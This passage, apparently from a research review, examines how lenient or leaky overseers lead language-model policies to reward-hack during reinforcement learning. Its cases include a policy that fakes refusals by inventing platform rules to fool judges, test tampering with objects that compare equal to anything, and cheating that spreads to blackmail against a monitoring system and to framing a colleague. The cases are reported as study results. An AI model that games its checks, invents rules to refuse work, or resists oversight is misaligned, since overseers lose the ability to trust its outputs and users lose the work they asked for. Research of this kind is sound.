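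Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent must keep some cost below a limit, have several reasons for starting leniently. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) warns that a very low limit can produce policies that fail at the task. *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds that early in training, the network that predicts future costs is unreliable and may punish harmless actions. An agent may also settle into a safe routine before it has explored enough to do the task well. The paper's remedy is a limit that falls in a straight line:

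d′ = ( η − (η − 1) · min(e, E)/E ) · d

where d is the final limit, e is the current epoch, E is the epoch at which the limit reaches its final value, and η sets how lenient the start is. With d = 25, η = 2 and E = 100, the limit starts at 50, reaches 37.5 after 50 epochs and stays at 25 from epoch 100.

*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) first trains a policy with no limit on constraint violations. It then measures how badly that policy breaks the constraints, uses the result to set the first limit, and tightens the limit to zero in stages.

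*PACT* (2026) trains robots by raising the strength of the safety constraints from 0 to 1 over a series of rounds and limiting how much the policy can change in each. It argues that imposing the constraints all at once can push the robot into unfamiliar situations, where it loses the ability to do its task. It also proves that the expected cost under its schedule never rises from one round to the next if costs are bounded. That proof covers only the constraints, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot keeps its skills.

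Some safety researchers start cautiously instead. Tzannetos and colleagues describe a method by Koprulu and others that limits violations during training by starting with tasks that cause few of them and moving to more rewarding tasks later. This makes sense for a physical robot, which can do damage while it learns.

None of the language-model comparisons above tightened a standard for harmful answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) suggests starting with correctness and gradually giving more weight to qualities such as style or safety, but leaves this to future work. The closest evidence is the experiment described earlier in which Gao and colleagues delayed a reward for abstaining, but they also changed things other than the timing.

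There are good reasons to doubt that the results on length carry over to safety. The models in those experiments could already solve many of the problems and only had to do so in fewer words. A developer can also shorten a length budget in steps as small as one token. Finally, a correct answer that runs too long does no harm during training, whereas a lenient limit on harm rewards some harmful answers until the developer tightens it, and the model may keep giving them afterwards.

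## What does a lenient overseer risk?

When a lenient overseer accepts bad work, training makes that work more common, whereas training under a strict overseer that rejects every attempt mostly wastes computation. The lenient overseer's failure is also harder to notice, because the reward curve stays flat when training stalls but rises in the same way whether the policy is really improving or exploiting the overseer's mistakes.

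Here, a lenient overseer is one that accepts bad outputs. An overseer may do this because its pass mark is low, or because its criteria have a loophole, even if its pass mark is very high.

### Why a gap is worse than random error

Suppose a policy solves 2% of a set of hard problems, and the overseer accepts 1% of wrong answers. If it makes these errors at random, a wrong answer scores 0.01 on average and a correct one scores 1, so training still strongly favours correct answers.

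Now suppose that the overseer always accepts the 1% of wrong answers that share some trick, and rejects all other wrong answers. The trick scores 1, as a correct answer does. If training scales up all accepted answers in proportion until no others are left, the policy ends up with 67% correct answers and 33% tricks. Youden's index starts at 0.99 in both cases, but in the second it falls to zero because the overseer accepts every wrong answer the policy still gives.

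A trick can also spread faster than this, since one trick may work on every prompt while each problem needs its own solution.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which gaps a policy finds first. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model comparing its answers to a reference. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". On average, a trick earns

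N · p · f

rewards per training step, where N is the number of attempts, p is the share of attempts that use the trick, and f is the chance that the judge accepts it. With 256 attempts, a trick that the policy uses 1% of the time and the judge accepts 80% of the time earns about two rewards per step.

The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick to take hold had the highest value of this product in all 12 runs, but it was the trick the judge accepted most readily in only six. To predict which weakness the policy will exploit, a developer therefore needs to know both the judge's weaknesses and what the policy tends to write.

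Lyu and colleagues first had to finetune the model to use the tricks. The original model had used a trick in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and control runs without this finetuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

Exploitation appeared on hard problems, where the original model's accuracy was about 17%, but never on easy ones, where it was 76%. This is because of how the advantage is calculated. In a group of eight, a trick gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only attempt to pass, but only +0.58 if five honest attempts also pass. A high pass mark can therefore make a loophole more dangerous by failing more honest attempts, as in the earlier example of the disguised copy.

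### Policies that learned to fool their judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, which scored responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Each small judge then provided the reward for training a policy, and the gold-standard judge scored the policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

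Some of the small judges gave a score directly. Others first wrote out their reasoning, and most of these had learned to do so by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold standard | Policies' results under the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| The same, with a written rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
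| 4 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | High scores |

A judge's agreement score, measured out of 100, poorly predicted how well the judge would train a policy. With every judge that didn't reason, the policy's training reward climbed towards the maximum, but its gold-standard score eventually fell. Using a larger judge of this kind delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

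The high scores in the last two rows came from another kind of hacking. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. A Llama-3.1-8B policy replied that the platform's rules prohibited it from writing text of any kind. It then wrote a line that appeared to end the response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a rule that banned this exact request. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in all 100 responses they inspected. The gold-standard judge kept giving such responses high scores, even after they rewrote its instructions several times to target the pattern.

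The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this policy's responses above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the 8-billion-parameter model ahead of Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39%, but a similar policy trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs scored 86%, almost level with OpenAI's o3.

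Policies that started from two other models scored lower on the benchmark, and newer judges may detect this trick. Even so, checking with a stronger judge did not expose the problem. The small judges may have picked up the gold-standard judge's blind spots when they learned to imitate its reasoning, which would explain why a policy trained to fool a small judge also fooled the gold-standard judge.

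### A weak test suite that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found a much milder effect, with its main hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. The overseer was a set of tests from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. MBPP has about three tests per task, so some faulty programs pass. A later extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 more per task.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests or only the extra ones as the reward. The two versions were otherwise identical, and Zhang repeated each with five random seeds. On 292 new tasks, graded with the extra tests, the models trained on the stricter tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper confidence bound was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance.

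The original tests rewarded a lot of bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed them in training but failed the extra tests, and judged that 47.57% were wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits. The estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 36% to 60%, and it fell from 69% as Zhang refined the rules for excluding faulty tests. In two other model families, the shares were 45% and 63%.

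A check that takes little compute could predict before training where this would happen. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and looked for ones that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the tasks this check flagged, 46% of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks.

But these false acceptances did not become more common during training. They made up about 15% of rewarded programs at both the start and the end. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and training didn't seem to teach new ones. The share didn't grow in 800-step runs with the two other families either, although for one of them the test would probably have missed a rise of four points.

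### Why the two results differ

A fake refusal works on almost any prompt, so each reward for it makes the policy more likely to use it everywhere, whereas a bug that three tests miss is usually specific to one task. A trick can also outscore the best honest answer the policy can write when answers are scored from 0 to 9, but a faulty program never scores more than a correct one on a pass/fail test. Faulty and correct programs that pass in the same group get the same advantage. The reward goes entirely to faulty code only when every passing program in the group is faulty, which happened in 12–14% of the groups with at least one pass.

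A third experiment supports the idea that the dangerous tricks are the ones that work everywhere. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) also used software tests as the reward, but a program could tamper with the tests, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to anything.

| Overseer | Bad work that passes | Does it work on other prompts? | What happened |
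|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | A refusal with an invented policy | Yes | It took over the policy's responses |
| Few tests per task | Ordinary bugs | Rarely | They stayed at about 15% of rewarded programs |
| Tests open to tampering | Objects that claim to equal anything, and similar tricks | Yes | They reached about 65% of all attempts |

In the last experiment, the pass rate on the training tests rose to 86%. On a complete set of tests, it peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. The model had 14 billion parameters, about nine times as many as Zhang's, so it may also have been more capable of finding the tricks. Training length could matter too, since Liu and colleagues' policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply, and Zhang's longest runs ended at 800.

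### Do the habits last after the standard tightens?

A strictness schedule relies on the policy dropping its bad habits once they stop earning rewards. Beigi and colleagues tested this by switching a model to the complete tests when it was cheating in 40% of its attempts. The cheating rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%.

The model had not lost the ability to cheat, though. When training went back to the original tests after 80 steps under the complete ones, cheating returned to 25% of attempts in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. When asked how a faulty program might get past the tests, the model could also recognize the exploits about as well as before the switch to the complete tests.

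The stricter standard worked for as long as it applied, but the model could quickly go back to cheating once the old loophole was available again. This is partly because a policy that still cheats 3% of the time does so at least once in 22% of groups of eight, which gives training some cheating to reinforce from the start.

When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three known exploits, the model switched to the third and used it in 49–61% of attempts. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated systems of rules, such as pharmaceutical patents. After the researchers patched a loophole, the model often reused the same underlying exploit in wording that complied with the patch.

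Other evidence suggests the habit can depend heavily on context. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models trained with a prompt that described a loophole exploited it almost every time, but almost never did so without that description. This result is reassuring about ordinary use, but the experiment didn't test what happens when training continues under a stricter standard.

### Can cheating spread to other behaviour?

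In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) says these models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine oversight. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces much broader ones.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would normally fail, and the prompt described possible exploits. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to misbehave in other evaluations, including one where it could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. Misbehavior did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

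The overseer in this experiment was both too strict and too lenient. It failed honest work and accepted cheating, so the policy could earn a reward only by cheating.

When the prompt included a statement that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved far less elsewhere, about as little as models that never learned to cheat. Training the model beforehand on 56,000 documents with a similar message made its statements about reward hacking more favourable, but after reinforcement learning it misbehaved even more than models trained without the documents.

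In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models usually learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One small model framed a colleague for a violation in 65% of trials of one test, but its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was only 12.8%. The largest model's misbehaviour increased little in one setting and decreased significantly in another.

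Cheating can spread to other behaviour, but it often doesn't. The risk may also be smaller for accidental errors like those in Zhang's study, where the model wrote a faulty program that happened to pass and didn't look like cheating. Zhang did not test for wider misbehaviour.

### Stopping before the damage

Over-optimization means that a policy keeps scoring higher with its overseer while its real quality peaks and then declines. Lambert points out in *Over Optimization* that this differs from memorizing the training examples. The policy gets better at earning the overseer's approval on new prompts as well as old ones, so testing with new prompts but the same overseer will miss the problem.

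Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use a small number of expert judgements to catch it. A cheaper model serves as the everyday overseer, and one version of their method works like this:

1. An expert scores a sample of the policy's current outputs and explains the scores in writing.
2. The algorithm uses these explanations to write better grading instructions for the everyday overseer.
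3. The policy trains with that overseer for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores about 100 new outputs.
5. If the expert's scores have clearly fallen, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise it returns to step 3.

They check this often because they found over-optimization hard to reverse.

In the experiments, stronger language models stood in for human experts. One policy wrote short stories and another planned experiments in AI alignment research. The benchmark was the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which takes far more expert judgements. For stories, the five-step method achieved up to 35% of that improvement with a fiftieth of the expert judgements, while an everyday overseer without updates achieved 8%. For research plans, the five-step method achieved about 35%, no better than the 39% without updates.

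Finetuning the everyday overseer on the expert's full explanations worked much better. It achieved about 80% of the improvement on stories with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and all of the improvement on research plans with 10 times fewer. This version updated the overseer at fixed intervals, without waiting for signs of over-optimization, so the gains seem to come mostly from a better overseer and less from knowing when to stop.

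### The standard for training and the standard for release

The expert check in step 4 only has to show whether training should continue, not how the policy could improve. Likewise, a test used to decide whether to release a model doesn't have to show how to improve it, so the test can be as strict as the risk requires, even if nearly every model fails it.

Suppose a developer will release a model only if it gives no harmful answer to 3,000 randomly chosen prompts. If the grader makes no mistakes, a pass shows with 95% confidence that the model's true rate of harmful answers is below 0.1%. A model with a rate of 1% would pass about once in 12 trillion tries. This verdict works as a release test, but it would be useless as a training reward because practically every version of the model would fail.

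Keeping the two standards separate also keeps the policy from training directly against the release test. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the complete tests would have exposed a model that looked excellent on the training tests. But separation is not enough if both overseers share a weakness. Liu and colleagues' gold-standard judge never scored the policies during training, but the policies' fake refusals still fooled it. A release standard should therefore include different kinds of checks, such as running the code or having people read the responses.

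Repeated testing also weakens the protection a release test gives. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing and a developer tests 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Training on the examples a model failed makes the release test part of training, so the developer then needs new test examples.

A model that has never trained under the release standard may also be unable to meet it, and the developer can't tell from a "fail" verdict how to fix that. How serious this is depends on how much the two standards have in common. Zhang's models trained on three tests per task did almost as well on the stricter tests as models trained on the stricter tests themselves. But Patel and colleagues' game agents trained with four lives eventually fell behind those trained under the one-life rule.

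Developers can narrow the gap by closing loopholes during training without raising the standard for honest work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), better-protected test environments cut existing models' exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while their task success rate stayed at about 83%. The experiment involved no training, but it suggests that an overseer can be much stricter about cheating without making the task harder to pass.
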